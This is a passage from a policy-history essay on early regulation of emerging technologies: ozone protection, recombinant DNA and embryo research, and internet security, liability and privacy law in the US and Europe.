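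A more lasting weakness of the protocol is its exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Governments allowed it on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape into the air. Industrial emissions are still delaying the ozone layer's recovery (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Together with spacecraft debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

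Enforcement depends on measuring the air as well as on governments' reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, but they could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that have too few.

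## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA and embryo research

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill from it. Within two years, American officials had written safety rules for the technique. In 1990, the British Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, when scientists could keep one alive for only about a week. Both rules were proactive. American officials had relaxed most of theirs by 1982, but the British limit is still law.

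### The 1974 pause

To copy a gene, biologists cut it out of an organism's DNA, splice it into a small loop of DNA that can reproduce inside a bacterium, and let the bacterium multiply. In the early 1970s they nearly always used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Morone and Woodhouse trace the controversy over recombinant DNA to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to give this bacterium DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals. Colleagues asked what would happen if a laboratory worker became infected, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

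In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks of recombinant DNA, and Berg became chairman of its committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

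The committee had no authority over researchers, but they observed the pause. It was a small burden, since few laboratories could yet do this work and the international meeting was only months away.

### Asilomar and the containment levels

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded their conclusion that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead under safeguards. Scientists would have to plan containment into each experiment and match it to the estimated risk, using four agreed levels.

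| Level of risk | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments with hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be slight | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seemed unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
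| Moderate | Experiments that might well produce a significant cause of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing into the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Experiments that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants trusted biological barriers most, because a spill or a careless worker would matter much less if the bacteria could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought no available containment was good enough for some experiments, including copying genes from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

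They also expected to be wrong about some of the risks. Protection would start out strict, and annual meetings would revise it as evidence came in. The Montreal Protocol later had a similar review cycle, although its members used it to tighten the rules.

### Rules attached to grants

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They banned six types of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and assigned every other type a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. A scientist copying random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, could use a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, the most thoroughly tested weakened strains, or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. To qualify as EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. NIH did not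 approve a strain that met this standard until December, so some permitted experiments had to wait.

NIH did not need a new statute for this because a government agency can attach conditions to its grants. It funded much of the biology research at American universities and required each university to set up a committee to check that laboratories met the standard. Scientists had to take the rules seriously because their next grant depended on NIH. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew part of his funding.

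Regulating through grant conditions had limits. The conditions did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. NIH also wanted the research it was regulating to succeed. Its director could impose rules without a vote in Congress, and a later director could remove them the same way. The British government set up an expert advisory group in 1976, and in 1978 it used existing workplace safety law to make laboratories report their experiments. Both governments adopted early controls without an accident prompting them, which suggests that the scientists' warning was enough to get rules of some kind.

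### Cambridge, Congress and the bills that failed

The public dispute over recombinant DNA began as scientists were settling their own disagreements about it. In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to convert part of an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a laboratory for fairly risky experiments. Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and environmental groups that had fought nuclear power joined them. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, warned of "a disease that can't be cured—even a monster".

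The city council asked for a temporary halt and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil company, to study the question. After months of testimony the panel recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra precautions, and in early 1977 the council wrote the recommendations into a local law. Other towns and states held similar debates. The few that passed laws mostly required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, according to Morone and Woodhouse.

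Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills in 1977 and held twenty-five hearings. The leading Senate bill, from Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, would have created a national commission much like the one that regulates nuclear power. The commission could have licensed and inspected laboratories and fined violators. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Kennedy later withdrew his support, and none of the sixteen bills reached the floor of either chamber. Members proposed only two bills in 1978 and none in 1979.

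The hearings, the number of bills and the heavy press coverage show that a policy window was open in 1977, but it closed without a law. Kennedy, a prominent policy entrepreneur, had a draft bill ready. He had no disaster to point to, but neither did the backers of several laws that passed. The bigger obstacle was that the experts whose warning had alarmed Congress now said it had been exaggerated.

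### Did scientists close ranks?

Scientists had some evidence for changing their minds. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. All the bacteria died within days. Researchers also tested the stools of 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. However, people taking antibiotics were more susceptible.

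NIH also paid for a "worst-case" experiment, in which researchers tried to make a dangerous organism. They put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so far less often than the virus alone. Critics replied that this one combination had created a new route of infection.

Morone and Woodhouse think this controversy ended, while nuclear power remained divisive, because researchers could run tests like these. Nobody could stage a reactor meltdown to see how bad it would be, so experts kept disagreeing and politicians kept quoting them against each other. This is a good explanation of why the rules stayed relaxed, but a weaker one of why the bills collapsed. The researchers published the worst-case results in 1979, after Congress had lost interest. In 1977 legislators had the feeding studies and a growing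 consensus among prominent biologists, and universities and scientific societies were lobbying them heavily.

Critics saw self-interest in that consensus. A national commission on recombinant DNA would have restricted scientists themselves, some of whom were starting companies, whereas nuclear regulation had restricted an industry. Critics argued that scientists aired their doubts freely until outsiders threatened to take control. The historian Susan Wright and others extended the criticism to Asilomar, where the organisers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings from the discussion. This left a technical question about containment that biologists could claim to answer better than anyone else, and little for legislators to decide.

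The organisers' defenders answer that four days were barely enough to agree on laboratory safety, and that gene therapy was still far off. Morone and Woodhouse point out that the Atomic Energy Commission also both funded and regulated its field, yet nuclear power experts disagreed in public for years. Scientists can also build careers on proving the majority wrong. Berg's committee had asked a federal agency to oversee the work, which suggests it was not trying to keep the government out.

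The critics seem right about the effect of the narrow agenda, whatever the motive. NIH added representatives of public interest groups to its advisory committee only in 1978, after the argument had begun to fade. But NIH also relaxed the early rules, as their drafters had promised. It revised them in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, each time allowing more experiments at lower levels of containment. By spring 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment outright. It considered abolishing the guidelines that year but kept them, and a much lighter version still applies to the institutions it funds.

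### The 1986 framework

Participants at Asilomar had warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring serious problems later. Medical uses fitted easily into existing law. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria under the same safety and efficacy standards as any other drug.

Agricultural uses were harder to regulate. Scientists in California had altered a bacterium to help protect crops from frost and wanted to spray it on a potato field, a kind of release that the 1976 guidelines had banned. NIH approved the trial, opponents sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, delayed it. NIH had designed its rules for laboratories and was poorly equipped to judge how a microbe would behave outdoors.

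In June 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among agencies under existing laws, without asking Congress for a new one. The FDA regulated drugs and food, and the Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might become pests. The EPA regulated microbes used as pesticides, and it treated many other engineered microbes as new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The framework was based on the assumption that a product's features determine its risk, whatever technique produced it. European governments adopted separate laws for genetically modified crops.

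Using old laws was quick, and the framework has lasted forty years. The field trial in California went ahead in 1987. But the old laws did not always cover the new products. The Department of Agriculture had authority over engineered plants mainly because developers often made them with DNA from plant pests, which newer methods did not need. The department rewrote its rules in 2020, and a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024.

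### A birth that opened a policy window

Britain's embryo law has its origins in the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), near Manchester in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. In 1982 public concern led the government to set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, according to MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*.

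Louise Brown's birth was sudden and unprecedented, but it fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event only loosely because she was healthy. People worried about what scientists might do next. For the first time, human embryos existed outside the body, and no British law governed who could create them, store them or experiment on them. Doctors often produced more embryos than they could safely implant, so someone had to decide what happened to the rest. In Kingdon's scheme, a problem can reach the agenda without any damage. This one took four years to do so, much longer than problems took after most of the accidents in aviation and chemicals.

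The Warnock committee reported in July 1984. It recommended a licensing authority for IVF and embryo research, and a ban on growing any embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. The primitive streak, a line of cells that shows where the body will form, appears at about that point. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argued that it was not yet one individual. An American government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but the United States never made it law.

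Warnock also defended the 14-day limit on practical grounds, saying that the number could have been slightly different but that a law needed a fixed point and "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge, 2026). Three of her committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

### The bill of 1985

The first attempt to legislate on embryo research in Britain nearly ended it. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting for an Ulster constituency, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. On February 15, 1985, the House of Commons voted for it by 238 to 66. But the bill had no government time, and opponents used parliamentary procedure to prolong debate until the available hours ran out, so the bill failed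 and the research continued.

In January 1985 a British woman gave birth to a baby for an American couple, and newspapers reported the payment she received. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies that July. The Warnock report had recommended the ban, so a draft already existed when the scandal broke. The ban is a standard case of a focusing event speeding part of a proposal into law.

### How researchers used the delay

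The British government did not introduce its own bill until November 1989. In 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had set up a voluntary licensing authority, which included lay members, inspected clinics and applied the Warnock committee's 14-day limit. When MPs debated a statutory regulator, they could draw on four years of experience with the voluntary one.

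Scientists, doctors and sympathetic MPs founded a campaign called Progress in late 1985. It brought legislators together with families affected by inherited disease and presented embryo research as a way to have healthy children. Supporters began to call an embryo in its first 14 days a "pre-embryo". David Davies, who had served on the Warnock committee, objected that they were manipulating words to influence an ethical debate.

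The government offered MPs two versions of the clause on embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under licence, and let them vote as they wished. Days before the decision, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The doctors had tested a single cell from each embryo to avoid implanting one with a serious inherited disease. On April 23, 1990, the Commons voted to allow research by 364 to 193.

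The swing since 1985 was large, but the two votes are hard to compare. Powell's bill came up on a Friday, when few MPs attend, and only 304 voted, compared with 557 in 1990. Opponents of research lost 45 votes, while supporters gained 298. An election had also changed the House's membership. The campaign for research probably won more votes by bringing in MPs who had stayed away in 1985 than by changing the minds of those who had voted for the ban. The window for a ban was already closing in 1985.

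The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and its licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), started work in 1991. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) describes it as the first body of its kind in the world. Doctors and scientists cannot chair it or make up a majority of its members. Ruth Deech, who later chaired it, told the House of Lords that a bishop, a rabbi and an actress had served with her, according to Hansard (2026). It is a crime to do research on an embryo beyond 14 days, or past the first appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner, and no licence can permit it.

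### Why one rule loosened and the other held

The American containment levels depended on how dangerous the bacteria were, which experiments could test. When estimates of the danger fell, the precautions lost their justification. Experiments could not show in the same way that the 14-day limit on embryo research was too strict. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) describes the limit as "a social agreement about what was acceptable" and praises its clarity. Scientists who wanted a longer limit had to persuade the public that the benefits justified reopening a moral compromise.

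Legal form also affected how easily the rules could change. NIH could rewrite its guidelines after a committee meeting, but only Parliament can change the 14-day limit, as the HFEA pointed out when it asked for an extension. Parliament has amended the 1990 Act by statute only once, in 2008, and it kept the limit.

The two rules also placed different burdens on scientists. The NIH guidelines delayed experiments that laboratories were ready to do and made some universities pay for new rooms, so researchers had strong reason to press for looser rules. The embryo limit blocked nothing that anyone could do in its first quarter of a century. In 2016 two laboratories reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and scientists began asking for a review soon afterwards. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, questions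 whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or just a signal that some things were off limits.

Her argument is a useful warning against judging a rule's success by its age, but it does not show that the limit was useless. Like the American ban on new uses of asbestos, the limit applied to something that nobody was yet doing and that no laboratories or patients depended on, so the technical window was wide open. It also gave MPs who disliked the research a firm restriction to vote for, and it let British scientists keep working legally in a field they might otherwise have lost.

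### The 14-day limit in 2026

The 14-day limit was still law in December 2026. The law now requires scientists to destroy some embryos that they could keep growing, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. Researchers want to study the weeks after day 14, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended a new limit of 28 days, according to *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, published by Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the campaign of the 1980s. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished its own review and recommended a maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists watch the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord close. Each project beyond day 14 would need its own justified time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence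 condition. The council based its advice partly on a public dialogue that included a summit of about 110 citizens.

Opponents make some of the same arguments as in the 1980s. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the Lords in June that an embryo's identity as an individual affects its moral status and that the 14-day limit should stay (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). Others accept the research but think scientists should learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer. Smajdor notes that the scientists promising benefits from an extension also have the most to gain from it, and that similar promises in earlier debates now look exaggerated.

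The limit does not cover structures that imitate an early embryo, which scientists can now build from stem cells without an egg or sperm. British law does not clearly regulate these models, so researchers follow a voluntary code published in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to create separate rules for them, because treating similar models as embryos has in effect stopped the research in Australia.

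The rest of the 1990 Act is also becoming outdated. The HFEA cannot fine clinics or oversee online companies that arrange treatment without carrying it out. One such company closed suddenly in December 2024 and left patients in difficulty. Robert Winston, who led the Hammersmith team, told the Lords that the authority was no longer fit for purpose, while Deech said that other countries had admired and copied it, but both wanted reform. The minister replied that the government was considering its options but had no time for reform in the current session of Parliament, according to Hansard.

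## The internet: security, privacy and harmful content

Britain set its limit on embryo research decades before any laboratory could reach it. The American government had a similar chance to regulate the internet early. The internet grew out of a military research network and still linked only about 60,000 computers in early 1989, but Congress set no security standards for it. The early law that has most shaped the internet, passed in 1996, shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Europe had a privacy directive by 1995, but most general laws on privacy and children's safety came after companies had built large businesses on people's data and attention.

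### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He apparently wanted to count the machines on the internet, but the worm kept reinfecting them until they slowed to a crawl. By morning it had reached computers at many universities and government laboratories.

According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an investigation by Congress's audit office, the worm exploited two flawed programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let people move between "trusted" machines without typing one. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws within two days. The worm destroyed no files. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers came from applying one university's infection rate to the whole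 internet, and a Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

The worm fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though a mild one. Within two weeks DARPA, the defence research agency that had created the original network, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams* describes CERT as an outgrowth of the worm. It had a five-person centre and about 100 specialists on call, but no authority over anyone. The GAO recommended a single body to set security policy, because nobody was in charge of the internet's 500 or so networks.

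Members of Congress introduced two bills that would have punished people who spread viruses, but neither would have required better software or passwords. The GAO doubted that the existing computer crime law clearly covered such cases, but in January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under it. He received probation, a fine and community service. Officials and legislators were paying attention to computer security after the worm, but nobody had a draft security standard ready for them.

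### Were the flaws locked in?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat the worm as a missed opportunity in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested as advice on regulating AI. They argue that the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, although researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. After 1988 the government left the problem to the courts. The network then opened to commerce, and once many more companies and users depended on it, the flaws had "effectively become locked in". Their estimate of the cost is hard to rely on, because they put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars, but also describe the damage as "millions of dollars annually".

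The worm is weak evidence that the internet's basic design was at fault. The GAO found that the worm looked like ordinary traffic and that the networks carried it without being infected. The weaknesses were in programs on individual computers and in how people managed those computers. Encrypting the connections between them would not have stopped the worm.

A rule could still have helped in 1988. Five federal agencies funded research networks and could have attached security conditions to the money, as NIH had done with recombinant DNA. They could have banned passwords that appear in dictionaries, required each site to name a trained manager, and set a deadline for installing patches. More than a month after the worm, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws it exploited. That same autumn, intruders entered computers at two research institutions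 through another flaw, which Berkeley had fixed in October. Vendors told the GAO that distributing a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars, so they would probably have resisted a deadline.

It is much less clear that a rule could have secured the whole network. The GAO concluded that no available fix would remove every weakness without sacrificing the openness that researchers needed. Encryption was slow on the computers of the time. Government policy was also an obstacle to a safer internet, because until the late 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon.

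Some of the weaknesses proved much easier to fix than others:

| Weakness in 1988 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| The two flawed programs | Programmers repaired them within days, but similar errors still turn up in new software |
| Easily guessed passwords | In April 2024 Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer smart devices |
| Slow repairs from vendors | Automatic updates became common, and an EU law will require makers of digital products to provide security updates from December 2027 |
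| Unencrypted traffic | The encrypted share of pages loaded in the Firefox browser rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to over 80 percent by 2020 |
| Networks that trust one another's claims about where to send traffic | Signed records that help to check these claims covered about half of all routes by 2024 |

Changing a protocol that thousands of networks share is much harder than replacing a program on one computer, because the first networks to adopt a safer version gain little until others follow. Even so, encryption of web pages spread quickly without a law, once a free service began issuing the necessary certificates and browsers began warning users about unencrypted pages. Lock-in describes the rules for routing traffic fairly well, but not the flaws that Morris exploited.

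The law on insecure software has changed more slowly than much of the technology. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* notes that American law still defines software makers' liability poorly and leaves most disputes to licence agreements that the makers write. It quotes two legal scholars who found that no court had held a software engineer professionally negligent for failing to write reasonably secure software. A legal duty to write secure software would have been easier to create in 1988, when the industry was much smaller.

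### How Section 230 became law

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was legally a publisher, like a newspaper, because it removed offensive posts, and so was responsible for the posts it left up. Four years earlier a federal judge had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review posts. Together, the rulings gave online services a strong reason not to moderate at all.

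Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, and it became law on February 8, 1996, as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of anything that someone else provides, and it is not liable for removing material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright claims.

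A court ruling prompted Congress to pass Section 230, which became law less than nine months later. It was part of the Communications Decency Act, most of which was about keeping indecent material from children. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main restrictions in June 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

### Why Section 230 is hard to change

Courts soon read Section 230 very broadly. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to act. In November 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable even for posts it had been told about. The text of the law did not obviously require this result, but other courts followed the decision.

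Companies such as Facebook and YouTube then grew under that reading. They could host billions of posts without checking each one first, and repeal would expose them to lawsuits on a scale that no early online service had faced. The United States wrote a similar protection into its 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

Politicians of both parties now dislike Section 230. CSIS explains that Democrats mostly want to reduce platforms' protection so that they will remove more harmful material, while Republicans want to limit it because they think platforms remove too many conservative views. A majority in Congress may well favour changing the law, but no specific change has won majority support.

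Congress has made one substantial exception to Section 230. Backpage, a classified advertising site, hosted advertisements for sex trafficking, and courts had ruled that Section 230 protected it from victims' lawsuits. A Senate investigation in 2017 found that the company had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. The Senate voted 97 to 2 for the exception in March 2018. Federal authorities used existing laws to shut Backpage down days before the president signed the bill, and prosecutors had used the bill's new offence only once by early 2021.

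Lawyers have since tried to get around Section 230 by suing over how a product works instead of what its users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about harm to a young user. Courts can reinterpret an old law without waiting for a policy window, though this can take decades.

Section 230 solved the problem Congress wrote it to address, and without it many services would probably have moderated less or not allowed posts at all. Congress did not include an expiry date or a scheduled review, so it can leave the law unchanged indefinitely. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, required its members to reconsider their rules at least every four years.

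### The FTC asks for a privacy law

Congress acted quickly on children's privacy. In June 1998 the FTC reported that 92 percent of the commercial websites in its sample collected personal information, while only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked for a law to protect children, and that October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. For adults, the FTC gave companies more time to regulate themselves.

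By 2000 most of the FTC's members had lost patience. That winter its staff checked 335 randomly chosen websites and 91 of the 100 busiest. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on "Privacy Online"* (2000) reports that 88 percent of the random sample now posted some kind of privacy notice. But only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal information met all four of the FTC's basic standards, even in part. On May 25, 2000, the chairman, Robert Pitofsky, asked the Senate to write the four into law:

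- **Notice.** A site must say what information it collects and how it uses it.
- **Choice.** People must be able to refuse further uses, such as marketing or sale to other companies.
- **Access.** People must be able to see the information held on them and correct or delete it.
- **Security.** A site must take reasonable steps to protect the information.

The FTC's members disagreed about the request. Swindle (2000), in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, dissented and called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed".

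Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice as chairman, took over in June 2001 and on October 4 declined to back Pitofsky's request for a law. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was too soon to know whether anyone could write a workable one. A 1999 law had made banks send their customers privacy notices, and he complained that "acres of trees died" to produce notices hardly anyone could understand. He also saw little reason to regulate websites more strictly than shops, and he wanted better evidence on costs. He promised 50 percent more resources for enforcing existing law and proposed a national "do not call" list for telemarketing, which opened in 2003. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, replied that companies were still failing to regulate themselves.

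### Did September 11 end the push?

Muris spoke 23 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many people have connected the two. Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief privacy adviser, makes the fullest case in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection*. He recalls that Congress was considering many internet privacy bills in 2001 and that one might well have passed. In a 1999 poll, more Americans had named loss of privacy as a leading worry for the new century than terrorism or world war. After the attacks, officials wanted agencies to share more personal information, and Congress expanded surveillance and lost interest in restricting how companies used data. Companies then put less effort into regulating themselves because they no longer feared a law.

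The September 11 attacks took up Congress's time and attention, but other evidence suggests that the push for privacy legislation was already failing. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, published the day of Muris's speech, reported that even the most basic privacy bills had begun to lose momentum before the attacks. Muris said his staff had spent four months on the new plan, so work on it must have begun around June, and he described national security as outside the FTC's job. eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* mentions the shift in Congress but also notes that Muris was a free-market advocate. CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) called his speech a reversal of Clinton-era policy, which is only partly right, because by Swire's own account the Clinton White House was "not quite ready" to support a comprehensive privacy law in 2000.

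A privacy bill also made progress after the attacks. In May 2002 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Online Personal Privacy Act* (2002), a bill from its chairman, Ernest Hollings. Some Republicans voted for it. UPI (2002) reported the vote as 15 to 9, and Datamation's *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate* as 15 to 8. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August, but it stalled there. Gaudin (2002), in *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*, reported that senators were busy with spending bills, the coming elections and homeland security. Businesses also objected to the cost of giving customers access to their records.

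The following decades are probably the best evidence that September 11 was not the only reason Congress passed no general privacy law. Swire describes a second wave of interest in privacy as memories of the attacks faded, and by 2012 the White House was proposing a privacy bill of rights, but Congress still did not pass a general law. The attacks probably helped to close a policy window that a change of president and business opposition were already closing.

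### Two disputes that have lasted since 2002

Congress has returned to privacy legislation several times since 2002 and got stuck on much the same two questions: whether a federal law should override state laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue. According to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round*, the 2022 bill came closest to passing.

| Bill | Overrides state laws? | Individuals can sue? | What happened |
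|---|---|---|---|
| Online Personal Privacy Act, 2002 | Yes | Yes | A Senate committee approved it, but the Senate never voted |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Mostly | In some cases, after a delay | A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Mostly | Yes | A House committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Yes | No | A House subcommittee held a hearing in June |

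The 2002 and 2026 bills would also both require a company to get permission before using sensitive data and let people opt out of other uses. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Republicans at the hearing wanted a single national standard to replace the privacy laws of 22 states. Democrats objected that the bill would take away rights people already had, such as Californians' ability to make every data broker delete their information with one request.

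Delay has made a federal privacy law harder to pass. In 2002, a national standard would have overridden very few state privacy laws, and businesses had little to fear from the states. As more states pass their own laws, businesses have more reason to want a single standard, but more residents could lose protections under it. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) urges Congress to act quickly because complying with so many laws is costly and confusing. That problem is real, but it has been getting worse for years and Congress still hasn't passed a law.

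### Europe's directive and its replacement

Europe was well placed to regulate internet privacy early because several countries had data protection laws by the 1980s, and the European Community needed to make them compatible so that businesses could move information across borders. The European Commission proposed a directive in 1990, and the EU adopted it in October 1995, when few Europeans had ever used the web. The directive regulated the internet proactively, but by accident, because its drafters were thinking mainly of company and government databases.

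The directive required every member country to pass a law covering notice, consent, access and security, and to create an independent authority to enforce it. Companies could send personal data outside the EU only where it would have adequate protection. This rule gave other countries a reason to copy the directive, and Swire notes that a steady stream of them passed privacy laws, largely to meet Europe's standard. The United States instead negotiated a special arrangement in 2000 under which American companies could promise to follow certain rules.

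By 2012 the directive was out of date and countries were applying it differently. In January the Commission proposed to replace it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly in every member country. American companies and officials lobbied hard to weaken it, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had copied. The documents showed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. The political scientist Agustín Rossi argued in a 2018 article that these disclosures saved the GDPR, which companies had been successfully weakening until the public started paying attention.

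The clause on giving Europeans' data to foreign governments supports his argument particularly well. An early draft of the GDPR restricted companies from doing this, but the Commission removed the clause before publishing the proposal, after American officials objected. A parliamentary committee restored a version of it in October 2013. Parliament also wanted fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with the Commission's 2 percent, and approved its text by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014. JD Supra's *International Privacy*, a review of 2013, describes critics who thought American lobbying had been "counter-productive" and had strengthened the proposal.

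There is good reason to doubt, though, that the GDPR needed Snowden's disclosures to survive. The draft was 17 months old when the disclosures began, and nobody had proposed abandoning it. Swire was already describing a new wave of privacy law, which he attributed to social networks, smartphones, targeted advertising and cloud computing. National governments were also slow to respond. In October 2013 their leaders declined to commit to finishing the law in 2014, and ministers did not agree on their own version until June 2015. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, almost three years after the disclosures began.

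The disclosures most likely made the GDPR stricter, but some new regulation would probably have passed without them. The final text set the maximum fine at 4 percent and kept a softer version of the clause on foreign governments. The GDPR does not control European intelligence agencies, since national security remains outside EU law. As with thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments, a scandal helped pass a law that mostly addressed other problems.

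Snowden's documents had a more direct effect in court. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used them to challenge the 2000 arrangement with the United States, and the EU's highest court struck it down in October 2015.

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and is still in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it, including its definition of personal data, to reduce the burden on businesses.

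### Cambridge Analytica and California

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Most had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but a Facebook friend had. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for two days in April but passed no privacy law. The FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier agreement with the agency.

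The campaign for a California privacy law began before the Cambridge Analytica story, although the law passed within four months of it and popular accounts often treat the scandal as the cause. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, filed a privacy initiative for the state ballot in 2017. Under California law, enough signatures put a proposal directly before voters. Mactaggart was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and he paid for most of the campaign himself.

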